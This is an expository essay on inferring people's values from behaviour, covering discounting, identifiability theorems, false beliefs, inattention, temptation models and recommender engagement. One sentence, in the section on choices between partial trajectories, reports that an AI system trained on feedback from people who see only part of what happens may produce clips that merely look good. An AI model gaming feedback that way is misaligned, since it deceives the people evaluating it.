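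However, the hyperbolic agent isn't indifferent to the loan from further away. At the start it gives the 20 a weight of 1/2 and the 40 a weight of 1/3, so the loan looks like a loss of about 3.3. This changes what the naive agent expects to do after joining, and the reward for buying has to rise by 2 to compensate. *Naive potential shaping* makes such adjustments using the values a naive agent calculates. *Sophisticated potential shaping* uses the values of an agent who correctly predicts its later choices, which is why the reward for buying didn't need to change in the sophisticated case.

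Skalse and Abate construct the adjusted rewards backward from the final states, since no simple formula gives them. They prove in their Theorem 5 that this works for any reward function and any choice of potentials.

### What the theorems rule out

Theorem 6 states that the behavior of a noisy sophisticated agent determines its reward function up to sophisticated potential shaping, and Theorem 7 is the equivalent for naive agents. This means that every shaped version of the true reward function produces the same behavior, and no other reward function does. One number for every state therefore remains unknown even with unlimited data.

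Both theorems apply to tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, since hyperbolic discounting can give infinite totals in tasks that go on forever. Skalse and Abate did not find an exact result for resolute agents. A resolute agent's values depend on how much time has passed, but a reward function cannot vary with time.

Theorem 8 covers all three types and applies when the observer changes the discounting. Suppose an agent can stop now for one reward or continue for another that arrives nine steps later. An agent with k = 1 gives the later reward a weight of 1/10, so adding 10 to the immediate reward and 100 to the later one leaves its behavior unchanged. For someone who doesn't discount, though, these changes add 90 in favor of continuing. With large enough additions or subtractions, the observer can reverse any recommendation without affecting the fit. By Theorem 8, some environment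 allows this whenever the two ways of discounting differ at any delay that could arise.

Theorem 9 shows that this problem also arises outside contrived environments. It applies to every environment of this kind in which the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, provided that the two ways of discounting differ over the first step. With k = 1, a reward one step away has a weight of 1/2, so the theorem applies to every exponential discounter except the one with γ = 1/2.

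Even that match is not enough in general, because Theorem 8 still applies at longer delays. In the gym example with γ = 1/2, staying home is best under reward A, but buying a membership is best under reward B. This discount factor would also be a strange standard for good advice, because if each step is a day, a reward ten days away gets less than a thousandth of its full weight.

These two theorems apply beyond hyperbolic discounting, for example to an observer who watches someone with γ = 0.9 and wants to know what the same person should do with γ = 0.99. An observer can advise a consistent person without changing how that person discounts, but correcting for hyperbolic discounting requires such a change. The ambiguity therefore matters exactly when the observer tries to remove the bias.

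How much this matters depends on what the observer knew beforehand. Because A and B make the same behavior equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An observer who began by thinking A fifty times as likely as B will still think so after ten thousand visits. For exercise, prior knowledge may be good enough, since most people know that exercise tends to be unpleasant first and beneficial later. Prior knowledge is less reliable for unfamiliar activities, or for people whose bodies and tastes are unusual.

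### When the discounting is unknown too

Economists usually have to estimate the discounting along with the rewards. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that economists cannot infer both from choices alone when the agent discounts exponentially. Abbring and colleagues extended the result to sophisticated agents with present bias. They proved that for any present-bias factor and any ordinary discount factor, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the observed choices perfectly.

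Economists find exactly one reward function where Skalse and Abate found many because economists pick one option and set its reward to zero in every state. This convention removes the freedom that potential shaping describes. Abbring and colleagues call it substantive. No data on choices and states could show it to be wrong, but it affects what the model predicts about many changes in circumstances.

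In the gym example, the agent has nothing left to choose once it has exercised, so the convention sets the reward in that state to zero. The only rewards that then fit the naive agent's behavior are +1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 afterward. This third reward function predicts the agent's behavior as well as A does, but it includes no benefit from exercise, so the best choice under it is to go home.

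To estimate the discounting, economists assume that some circumstance changes only an action's later consequences, an assumption called an *exclusion restriction*. They start with the last period, where there is no future to discount, so they can infer rewards directly from choices, relative to the option whose reward is set to zero. They can then use these rewards to calculate how much better it is to arrive in one state than in another.

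In the period before, an action may have the same immediate reward in two situations but lead to a future worth one unit more in the first. If the log odds of choosing it are 0.76 higher in the first situation, the person must be multiplying next period's value by 0.76, which is the product of the present-bias factor and the ordinary discount factor. Separating the two factors requires a third period, because the person multiplies a reward two periods away by the present-bias factor once and the ordinary factor twice.

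Even without present bias, one such restriction may not be enough to pin down the discount factor. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that it narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. The paper also shows that data can contradict exclusion restrictions, which is an advantage over assumptions that fit any behavior.

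Abbring and colleagues tried the method on simulated choices by a million people over three periods, with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and an ordinary discount factor of 0.5. It recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. When they drew 100 datasets with sampling error, the estimates spread along the curve where the two factors multiply to 0.4. An exponential model fitted to choices by the same kind of agent gave a discount factor of 0.40, which counts all of the present bias as impatience.

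They also applied it to purchases of margarine. A shopper's enjoyment of one brand shouldn't depend on today's price of another, but that price may help predict future prices. This gave them 3,400 usable pairs of situations. They report that the two factors were again hard to estimate separately, but the public version of the paper omits the estimates because the data are proprietary. An earlier exponential analysis of the same purchases estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week. Given the simulation, that figure could reflect severe impatience, present bias or some of each.

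### What can be learned from when people finish a task

Records of when people finish a task are much easier to obtain than data that satisfy exclusion restrictions, and finishing close to a deadline looks like a sign of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked what an analyst could learn from such records under favorable conditions. In their model, the cost or benefit of doing the task is drawn each day from the same distribution. The person sees today's value and decides whether to wait. The analyst knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day, given that they haven't finished already.

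They first proved that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person has present bias. With fewer days left, a better day is less likely to come, so waiting is worth less. They then proved that an analyst who can choose the distribution of daily costs can fit any such pattern with any present-bias factor and essentially any ordinary discount factor, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

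One of their examples is a parking fine due within thirty days. They compare a consistent person with a sophisticated person whose present-bias factor is 0.8, and give them slightly different distributions of the cost of paying. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a just over 73% chance of paying then. Their probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point on every day of the month.

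An analyst who assumes a particular payoff distribution can estimate present bias, but the estimate depends largely on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack simulated a perfectly time-consistent person, whose present-bias factor is 1, with five days to finish a task. The analyst knew the mean and spread of the payoffs but not the shape of their distribution. The estimated factor was about 0.82 under a normal distribution, 0.76 under a logistic, 0.63 under a Laplace and 0.56 under an extreme value distribution. For a choice between two options, the logistic assumption is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of random error, so an analyst using that model would have inferred substantial present bias in someone who had none.

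The fit barely indicated that the estimates were wrong, and giving the analyst 30 or 60 days of data did not correct them. This casts doubt on attempts to measure weakness of will from late coursework alone. Chebolu and Dayan's third simulated student, who waits for an interesting study to come along, presents the same problem.

Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider note that the result concerns a fixed environment with a single deadline, so data with changing deadlines or penalties may reveal more. Heidhues and Strack considered asking people each day what they would pay to avoid the task. If people wait because the task is much more burdensome on some days than others, the value of waiting should drop quickly as the deadline approaches, whereas for an impatient person it should drop more slowly. In their example, five days of answers revealed almost nothing, but twenty days gave a precise estimate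 of present bias, provided the analyst already knew the ordinary discount factor.

Looking for people who ask for an earlier deadline would not reveal present bias in this model. Nobody wants one, even people who know they have present bias, because an earlier deadline leaves fewer days on which the task might be easy. A lack of interest in commitment is therefore weak evidence that someone has no problem with self-control.

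### Asking for the same choice twice

A more direct approach is to have people make the same choice in advance and again when the moment arrives. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tedious tasks between two dates, first ahead of time and then again on the earlier date. A consistent person would divide them the same way both times. Participants put off more work when it was about to begin, which gave a present-bias factor of about 0.89. In a companion study with money, the factor was about 0.97, which is almost no bias. Participants with more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment.

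The gap between work and money probably arises because people can save or borrow money, so they needn't enjoy a payment on the day they receive it. They can't shift effort in this way. Cerrone and coauthors found a similar gap when they measured both in one experiment, with estimates of 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. Choices about money may therefore be a poor guide to how someone discounts exercise or cigarettes.

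Advance choices can also help identify the rewards. Suppose the gym asks the naive agent, at the start, to make a binding choice about whether to exercise at the next step. Exercising at that step looks worth 2 under reward A and about −1.3 under reward B. With β = 1, the agent commits to exercise 88% of the time under A and 21% under B, although it behaves the same under both rewards when its choices aren't binding.

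Write c for the reward from exercising and b for the reward one step later. The two kinds of choice give two equations:

c + b/2 = −1 (choosing at the gym)

c/2 + b/3 = 2 (choosing one step ahead)

The only solution is c = −16 and b = 30, the values in reward A. With 100 observations of each choice, the 95% interval for b would run from roughly 22 to 38, far from the −10 in reward B.

An exponential discounter's advance choices would not help in this way. One more step of delay multiplies both c and b by the same γ, so the second equation repeats the first. Preference reversal makes the hyperbolic agent hard to advise, but it also lets the observer tell the effort from the benefit. Skalse and Abate also prove that, from far enough in advance, a hyperbolic discounter prefers whichever of two policies has the higher undiscounted total. Choices made well ahead are therefore evidence of what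 the person would want without present bias.

This does not contradict Theorem 9, which allows exercise to have one reward for someone who has committed to it and another for someone who hasn't. The equations assume that the two rewards are the same, which is a kind of exclusion restriction and could be false if people resent being bound. Comparing behavior across environments relies on a similar assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that such comparisons can reduce the ambiguity for exponential discounters if the reward function is the same in every environment.

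Cerrone and coauthors, like many experimenters, had participants make several choices and then carried out one at random, so no single choice was certain to count. This method may understate present bias, since Reddinger (2025) found far more of it when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate.

A change of mind may also have nothing to do with discounting. Someone who agrees on Monday to do forty tasks on Friday, and on Friday does only thirty, may have given in to present bias, or may have learned during the week that the tasks take longer than they thought.

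## Separating what people want from what they falsely believe

Someone who does less of a task after learning that it takes longer than expected has changed their beliefs, not their values. Every inference about values from behavior depends on what the person believes, because people act on what they think will happen.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus one Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. He may want a book and wrongly think the library opens on Sundays. Or he may be almost sure it is closed, but need the book so badly that a slim chance justifies the walk. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the drop box.

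Suppose Harold believes the library is open with probability p, values the book at V, and values the effort of the walk at c. Going is then worth pV − c to him. The first term is 9 both when p = 0.9 and V = 10 and when p = 0.1 and V = 90, so Harold behaves the same way in both cases. An observer can therefore double the estimate of how much he wants the book, halve the estimate of his confidence, and still explain his behavior equally well.

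In the smoker example, too, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. If we ignore discounting and suppose that a cigarette gives 12.2 units of pleasure, smoking on 90 evenings out of 100 implies an expected harm of 10 units. The smoker could be certain of disease and value avoiding it at 10 units, or see a 1% chance of disease and value avoiding it at 1,000.

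### Planning on a belief

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which an agent cannot see the whole state of the world. In place of the state, the agent has a *belief*, b, which gives a probability to each state y that the world might be in. When the agent makes an observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b_new(y) ∝ P(o | y) × b_old(y)

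Here P(o | y) is how likely the observation would be if y were the true state. The agent then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, replacing Q(s, a) with Q(b, a), a value averaged over its belief. This value includes the benefit of what the agent might learn along the way, so the agent will make a detour to look at something if the information is worth the extra distance.

Suppose Harold starts out 80% sure that the library is open, and halfway there he sees dark windows. The windows are dark 10% of the time when the library is open and 80% of the time when it is closed. His belief that it is open falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16), or one third. If the rest of the walk takes 3 units of effort, he should carry on only if the book is worth more than 9 units of effort to him. Had he started out 95% sure, his belief would have fallen only to 0.70, and he should have carried on for any book worth more than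 about 4.3. So if Harold keeps walking, how much an observer can infer he values the book depends on what he believed before he saw the windows.

### The student and the food trucks

Baker and colleagues inverted this model to infer an agent's starting belief and rewards together. Evans and colleagues later did something similar for the walker who may not know the noodle shop has closed.

The test used animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he likes Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although that truck never appears.

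Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A simpler model, which ignored false beliefs by assuming that the student knew where every truck was, matched the ratings less closely for both desires (0.67) and beliefs (0.11).

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared more models over 73 such walks. The full model again did well, at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. One rival model did not represent the student's mind and instead converted his movements directly into ratings using ten fitted weights. It did much worse than the full model on desires (0.62) but about as well on beliefs (0.77). The belief ratings alone are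 therefore weak evidence that people reason in the way the full model describes.

A second experiment gave stronger evidence. People watched someone search for a favorite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts stood. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-based model, which now had 48 weights.

In both studies, the models matched people's ratings of beliefs less well than their ratings of desires. The 2011 paper suggests that this is because movements show what people want more directly than what they believe. For example, reaching for a glass shows that a person wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

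### A bar of chocolate

A purchase doesn't show what the buyer knows about the product. Suppose a shopper buys chocolate made with forced labor, and an observer wants to know whether she cares about forced labor. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that she cares and 0.3 that she knows how the chocolate was made, and treats the two as independent. She buys the bar with probability 0.1 if she both cares and knows, and with probability 0.8 otherwise.

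| | Before | Chance of buying | Product | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and knows | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Cares but doesn't know | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.40 |
| Doesn't care but knows | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.17 |
| Neither cares nor knows | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.40 |

The purchase lowers the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.42. It also lowers the probability that she knows, from 0.3 to 0.19, because ignorance is one explanation for buying. If the observer had been sure that she knew, only the first and third rows would have counted, and the probability that she cares would have been 0.015/0.135, or 0.11.

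If her knowledge never changes, watching her buy more chocolate hardly helps the observer learn whether she cares. The observer soon rules out that she both cares and knows, but a shopper who cares and doesn't know behaves exactly like one who doesn't care, so the probability that she cares settles at 0.41.

A change in what she knows is much more informative. Suppose she buys one bar and then reads a convincing report about where it came from. The probability that she cares rises to 0.77 if she doesn't buy the next bar and falls to 0.08 if she does.

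### Wrong ideas about how things work

Harold and the student are unsure what state the world is in. People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do, like a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such errors. In ordinary IRL, the observer calculates the value of each action from its real consequences. They used the consequences that the person expects:

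Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

T is the person's internal model, which gives the probability they assign to each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′.

An observer can't directly see what a person wants (R) or what they believe their actions will do (T), and different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by first watching people do tasks whose goals the observer already knows. Because R is known in these tasks, the person's actions are evidence about T, which the observer can then use to infer R in new tasks.

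Observing one known task is not enough to infer T, the person's model of what their actions do. If the observer sees the person head for only one target, a model in which every action leads straight to that target explains everything the person does. That model cannot explain how the person heads for other targets, so watching several tasks narrows down T. Assuming that T resembles the way actions really work also helps.

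In one simulation, a user moved around a 49-square grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL, which assumes the user understands the controls, learned the wrong rewards. Learning the user's mistaken model of the controls first, and then the rewards, gave accurate results. Learning both at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

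They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers used that slower version to model how players thought the game worked. Whenever a player pressed a key, their program estimated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the thruster that would take it there in the actual game.

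With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The help worked, but that doesn't prove the players held a false belief. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them. The researchers also knew the players' goal from the start, so only the simulation tested whether the method recovers unknown rewards.

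For the shopper, a known task might be avoiding an allergen. If she has a nut allergy and never buys a product that mentions nuts only in the small print, she probably reads labels. She is then more likely to have seen any statement about where the cocoa came from. Her purchases still wouldn't show whether she believed the statement or thought about it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this line of work, including the models of Evans and colleagues, is also limited by its assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who has practiced with a difficult machine, but not for a shopper who changes what she buys after reading a report on cocoa farming. Her change is the best evidence available about her values.

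### Facts that never come to mind

The shopper may have read that report last year and simply not think of it in the store. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, by Sounak Banerjee and colleagues, models this kind of inattention. A person plans with a simplified picture of the situation, C, that contains only some of the objects in it. The probability of using a given picture is

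P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward the person would actually get by acting as though only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of objects in C, which stands for mental effort, and H(C) represents a habit of noticing or overlooking certain things. People in this model tend to notice what matters for their goals, but habit can override this tendency.

In a small driving game, a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over one icy patch but avoids another where a skid would be more dangerous. A driver with a stronger habit crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered their habits toward ice and traffic cones fairly well. Habits toward parked cars were harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that nearly every driver takes them into account.

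Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether standard IRL could explain an inattentive driver by supposing that the driver likes ice. Even with the true rewards, an adjustable bonus for driving on ice, and adjustable noise and discounting, the model fitted badly. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So we can sometimes detect a wrong account of someone's attention from its poor predictions, unlike the wrong account of the smoker. But they picked this scenario to show that such failures can occur, and all their drivers were simulated.

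Their method also assumes the rewards are known, but the shopper's rewards are what we want to infer. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) jointly infers a person's rewards and their simplified picture of a grid. In its example, a person can reach one of two goals only by using notches in the grid. Someone who overlooks the notches goes to the other goal, and an observer who assumes they saw the notches will overestimate how much they like that goal.

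Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied the problem with people teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. If the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the teacher may not care about the distance, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. They model the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

φᵢ measures some feature of the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the teacher values it, and βᵢ is how much attention the teacher gives it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behavior. Just as Harold's walk is uninformative about the book if he thinks the library is certainly closed, a demonstration reveals nothing about a feature that gets no attention.

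Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the teacher which one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned.

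These differences are small, and they depend on the robot giving extra weight to the feature it had named as it learned from the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, explanations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When every group had the same weighting, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. The researchers had told everyone at the start that all four features mattered, so the study tests whether a reminder redirects attention, but not whether it can distinguish people who overlook a feature from people who don't care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

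### Choosing between outcomes

The observer can also show people what happens and ask which outcome they prefer. This is how Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate goals from beliefs. A *partial trajectory* is a short stretch of states and actions, like a clip from a longer film. They assume that people judge a clip by what happens in it and by what they expect to happen next:

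score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum adds up the rewards r within the clip. V(s_T) is the person's estimate of the value of what follows the final state, s_T, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. The person compares two clips, one showing a single step left to the grid's edge and the other showing two steps toward the treasure. If they mistakenly think the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, they may prefer the first clip. An observer who assumes that the person understands the grid will infer a large reward for going left. Marklund and Van Roy's model can instead attribute the choice to V, the person's estimate of the reward still to come after a clip ends, and leave the reward function r unchanged.

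They prove that this works in general under two main assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must come from some reward function, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first. The person must also imagine that a clip's effects on later events eventually fade. If r and V fit all the choices, r then ranks complete futures as the person does, even if the person's picture of the future is wrong.

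In one simulation, two people had the same goal in a 25-square grid, but one of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state, because the value of the final state, V(s_T), then cancels out.

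This requires weaker assumptions than IRL because clips show outcomes. Harold's walk shows what he was prepared to do for a chance at the book, but not how much he would value getting it. If a clip showed the shopper how the workers on the cocoa farm live, her choice would no longer depend on whether she already knew, but it still would if the clip showed only the store. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people can observe the states they care about, and they note that learning from people who see only part of what happens may encourage an AI system to produce clips that merely look good.

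### Choosing not to know

These models treat ignorance as involuntary. In the food-truck experiments, the student sees nearly everything in his line of sight, updates his belief correctly, and goes to look whenever looking is worth the walk. Under these assumptions, refusing free information is irrational unless the information couldn't change what the person does.

Suppose the shopper gets 2 units of pleasure from the chocolate, counts forced labor as a loss of 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that this bar involved it. Buying without checking is worth 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1. Reading the label first and buying only if the bar is free of forced labor is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Reading the label is therefore worth 0.8 to her, so an observer who sees her ignore it will conclude that she counts forced labor as a loss of less than 2 and would have bought the bar even if the label had disclosed it.

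But the label might also tell her that she has been buying such chocolate for years. Suppose learning this would cause her 10 units of pain. The expected pain of reading the label is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is more than the 0.8 she would gain. So she doesn't read it, even though she minds forced labor just as much as before.

The model fails here because the pain comes from her belief. Her past purchases are the same whether or not she reads the label, so a reward function that depends only on states and actions cannot represent the difference. One could include her beliefs in the state and assign rewards to them. The observer would then have to work out how much she minds forced labor and how much she minds knowing about it, and an unread label is evidence about both.

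Chosen ignorance also undermines the chocolate calculation, which assumed that knowing and caring are independent. People who care may be more likely to find out, or more likely to avoid finding out. The table compares the original assumption with a made-up example of each possibility, using the same chances of buying in all three cases.

| | Chance of knowing, if she cares | Chance of knowing, if she doesn't | Chance she cares, after a purchase | Chance she cares, if she turns out not to have known |
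|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| People who care find out | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| People who care avoid finding out | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Her ignorance is evidence against caring in the second row and evidence for it in the third. We can't tell from her purchases which row applies, but experiments in which people can decline to learn how their choices affect others offer some guidance.

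## Models of temptation and failed self-control

A tempted smoker lights up while still judging it better to abstain, which neither false beliefs nor changing preferences can explain. Discounting models also leave out the effort of resisting. A smoker who gets through the evening without a cigarette but keeps thinking about the packet has a worse evening than one with no cigarettes in the house, yet a discount curve assigns both evenings the same value.

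Models of temptation give each option two values, one for how good the person judges it to be and one for how strongly it tempts them. Mele draws a similar distinction between how highly people rate something and how much they want it.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. Each dish x has a value u(x), which is how she ranks it when she can commit to it in advance, and a value v(x), which is how strongly it tempts her at the table. At lunch she eats the dish with the highest u + v. In the morning, a menu A is worth

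U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the dishes on the menu. In other words, the menu is worth the u of the dish she eats, minus the gap between the strongest temptation on offer and the temptation of that dish. The gap is the cost of self-control. It is zero if she eats whatever tempts her most.

Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4. The table compares a moderate temptation with a strong one.

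| | v(cake) = 5 | v(cake) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for salad | 10 | 10 |
| u + v for cake | 9 | 12 |
| What she eats | Salad | Cake |
| Value of a menu with salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Value of a menu with both | 10 − 5 = 5 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Value of a menu with cake only | 4 | 4 |
| Most she would pay to remove the cake | 5 | 6 |

With the moderate temptation, she eats the salad, but having the cake on the menu halves the value of her lunch. With the strong temptation, she eats the cake, and having the salad on the menu makes no difference to the value of her lunch.

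Someone who likes cake, with u(cake) = 12 and no temptation, would make the same choice at lunch as the strongly tempted diner. What people eat depends only on the sum u + v, which is 12 for the cake in both cases. The two diners differ only in the morning, when the cake lover would pay nothing to have the cake removed and the tempted diner would pay up to 6.

That payment measures different things depending on what she would have eaten. If she would have given in, the 6 units are how much better she thinks the salad is. If she would have resisted, the 5 units are the cost of resisting, and an observer learns only that she thinks the salad is at least 5 units better. To interpret the payment, the observer therefore needs to know both her choice of menu and her choice of dish.

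Gul and Pesendorfer proved that this formula fits a person's choices among menus exactly when those choices meet four conditions. Three are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The fourth, *set betweenness*, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. When the formula fits, an observer can measure differences in temptation by changing the tempting option. If the restaurant replaces the cake with biscuits that have v = 3, and she still eats the salad, the value of the menu rises from 5 to 7, and this rise of 2 is the difference in temptation between the cake and the biscuits.

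Set betweenness can fail if ten desserts together are harder for a diner to resist than the most tempting one alone, or if she does not know in the morning what she will crave at noon. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude such cases to keep their model close to the standard one.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, if self-control is too difficult for her, she always eats the most tempting dish and behaves exactly like a sophisticated agent whose preferences change. If she can resist, she might still pay to remove a cake that she knows she won't eat, whereas a sophisticated agent with changing preferences would pay only to prevent a choice she expects to make. Removing the cake makes her unambiguously better off in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, because her preferences never change. If they did change, removal would satisfy her morning preferences but frustrate her lunchtime ones.

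### A patient self and an impulsive one

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) describe a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each moment. All of them get the same enjoyment from the present, but the short-run selves care only about the present. At each moment, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost, and the short-run self then acts. Fudenberg and Levine proved that such a person behaves like a single decision-maker who maximizes long-run value minus the cost of self-control, so an observer can treat the person as one planner with that added cost.

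Suppose a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of harm later, after ordinary discounting, so the long-run self values smoking at −3. If the displeasure of resisting equals half the pleasure forgone, or 2.5 units, the person abstains. If it equals 70% of the pleasure, or 3.5 units, the person smokes, despite counting the cigarette as a net loss.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the temptation value v can be any number that fits the choices. In the dual-self model, it depends on immediate pleasure, so evidence about how much someone enjoys cigarettes is also evidence about how hard they are to resist. The dual-self model also explains why commitment is easier than resistance. The short-run self does not care what will be in the house tonight, so the long-run self can skip buying a packet in the morning with almost no effort.

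The base version of the dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, but Fudenberg and Levine argue for relaxing them. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, they cite experiments in which people doing a demanding mental task showed less self-control, for example by eating more desserts. They take this as evidence that each further unit of self-control costs more than the last.

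In a made-up example, resisting a gap of d in temptation costs d²/5 instead of d. With salad and the moderately tempting cake on the menu, salad is worth 10 − 25/5 = 5 and cake is worth 4, so the diner still eats salad. The restaurant then adds an ice cream sundae with u = 0 and v = 8.

| | Value if resisting costs d | Value if resisting costs d²/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 64/5 = −2.8 |
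| Cake | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 9/5 = 2.2 |
| Sundae | 0 | 0 |

With the rising cost of self-control, the diner switches from salad to cake when a sundae is added to the menu, as a compromise, even though she never orders the sundae. *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2015) similarly argues that people's ability to resist temptation depends on what else is available. Boltzmann rationality rules this out because it makes the odds between two options independent of the rest of the menu. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would attribute the diner's switch to noise.

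The standard dual-self model is also too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to extra periods in which nobody decides anything, as Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found in *Timing and Self-Control*. The problem disappears if the short-run selves look at least a little way ahead. Without that correction, a smoker could appear to have more or less self-control depending on whether the model divides the same evening into minutes or hours.

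### When people watch more and enjoy it less

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or films to show people, are the main practical case. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that even a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy can fail if it treats time spent as a measure of happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

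In their model, a user watches items one at a time. After each one, the user still wants more with probability q. While that interest lasts, each item is worth v̄ on average and uses up time worth W elsewhere. But with probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The averages per visit are

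items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the items the user wanted to watch, and the terms with p cover the items watched after that interest ended. The user's reflective side foresees the average result and stays away if it is negative.

Take W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items per visit.

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Utility |
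|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a platform keeps testing more moreish content, visits double in length before the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits always gives the user zero utility. Better content can also lengthen visits, so visit length alone cannot distinguish better content from more moreish content. For example, with p = 0 and q raised to 8/9, the user again watches nine items, but the visit is worth 9 instead of 1.

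They also proved that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. This involves no temptation, so correcting for weak self-control would not fix it. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing time spent works nearly as well as maximizing utility.

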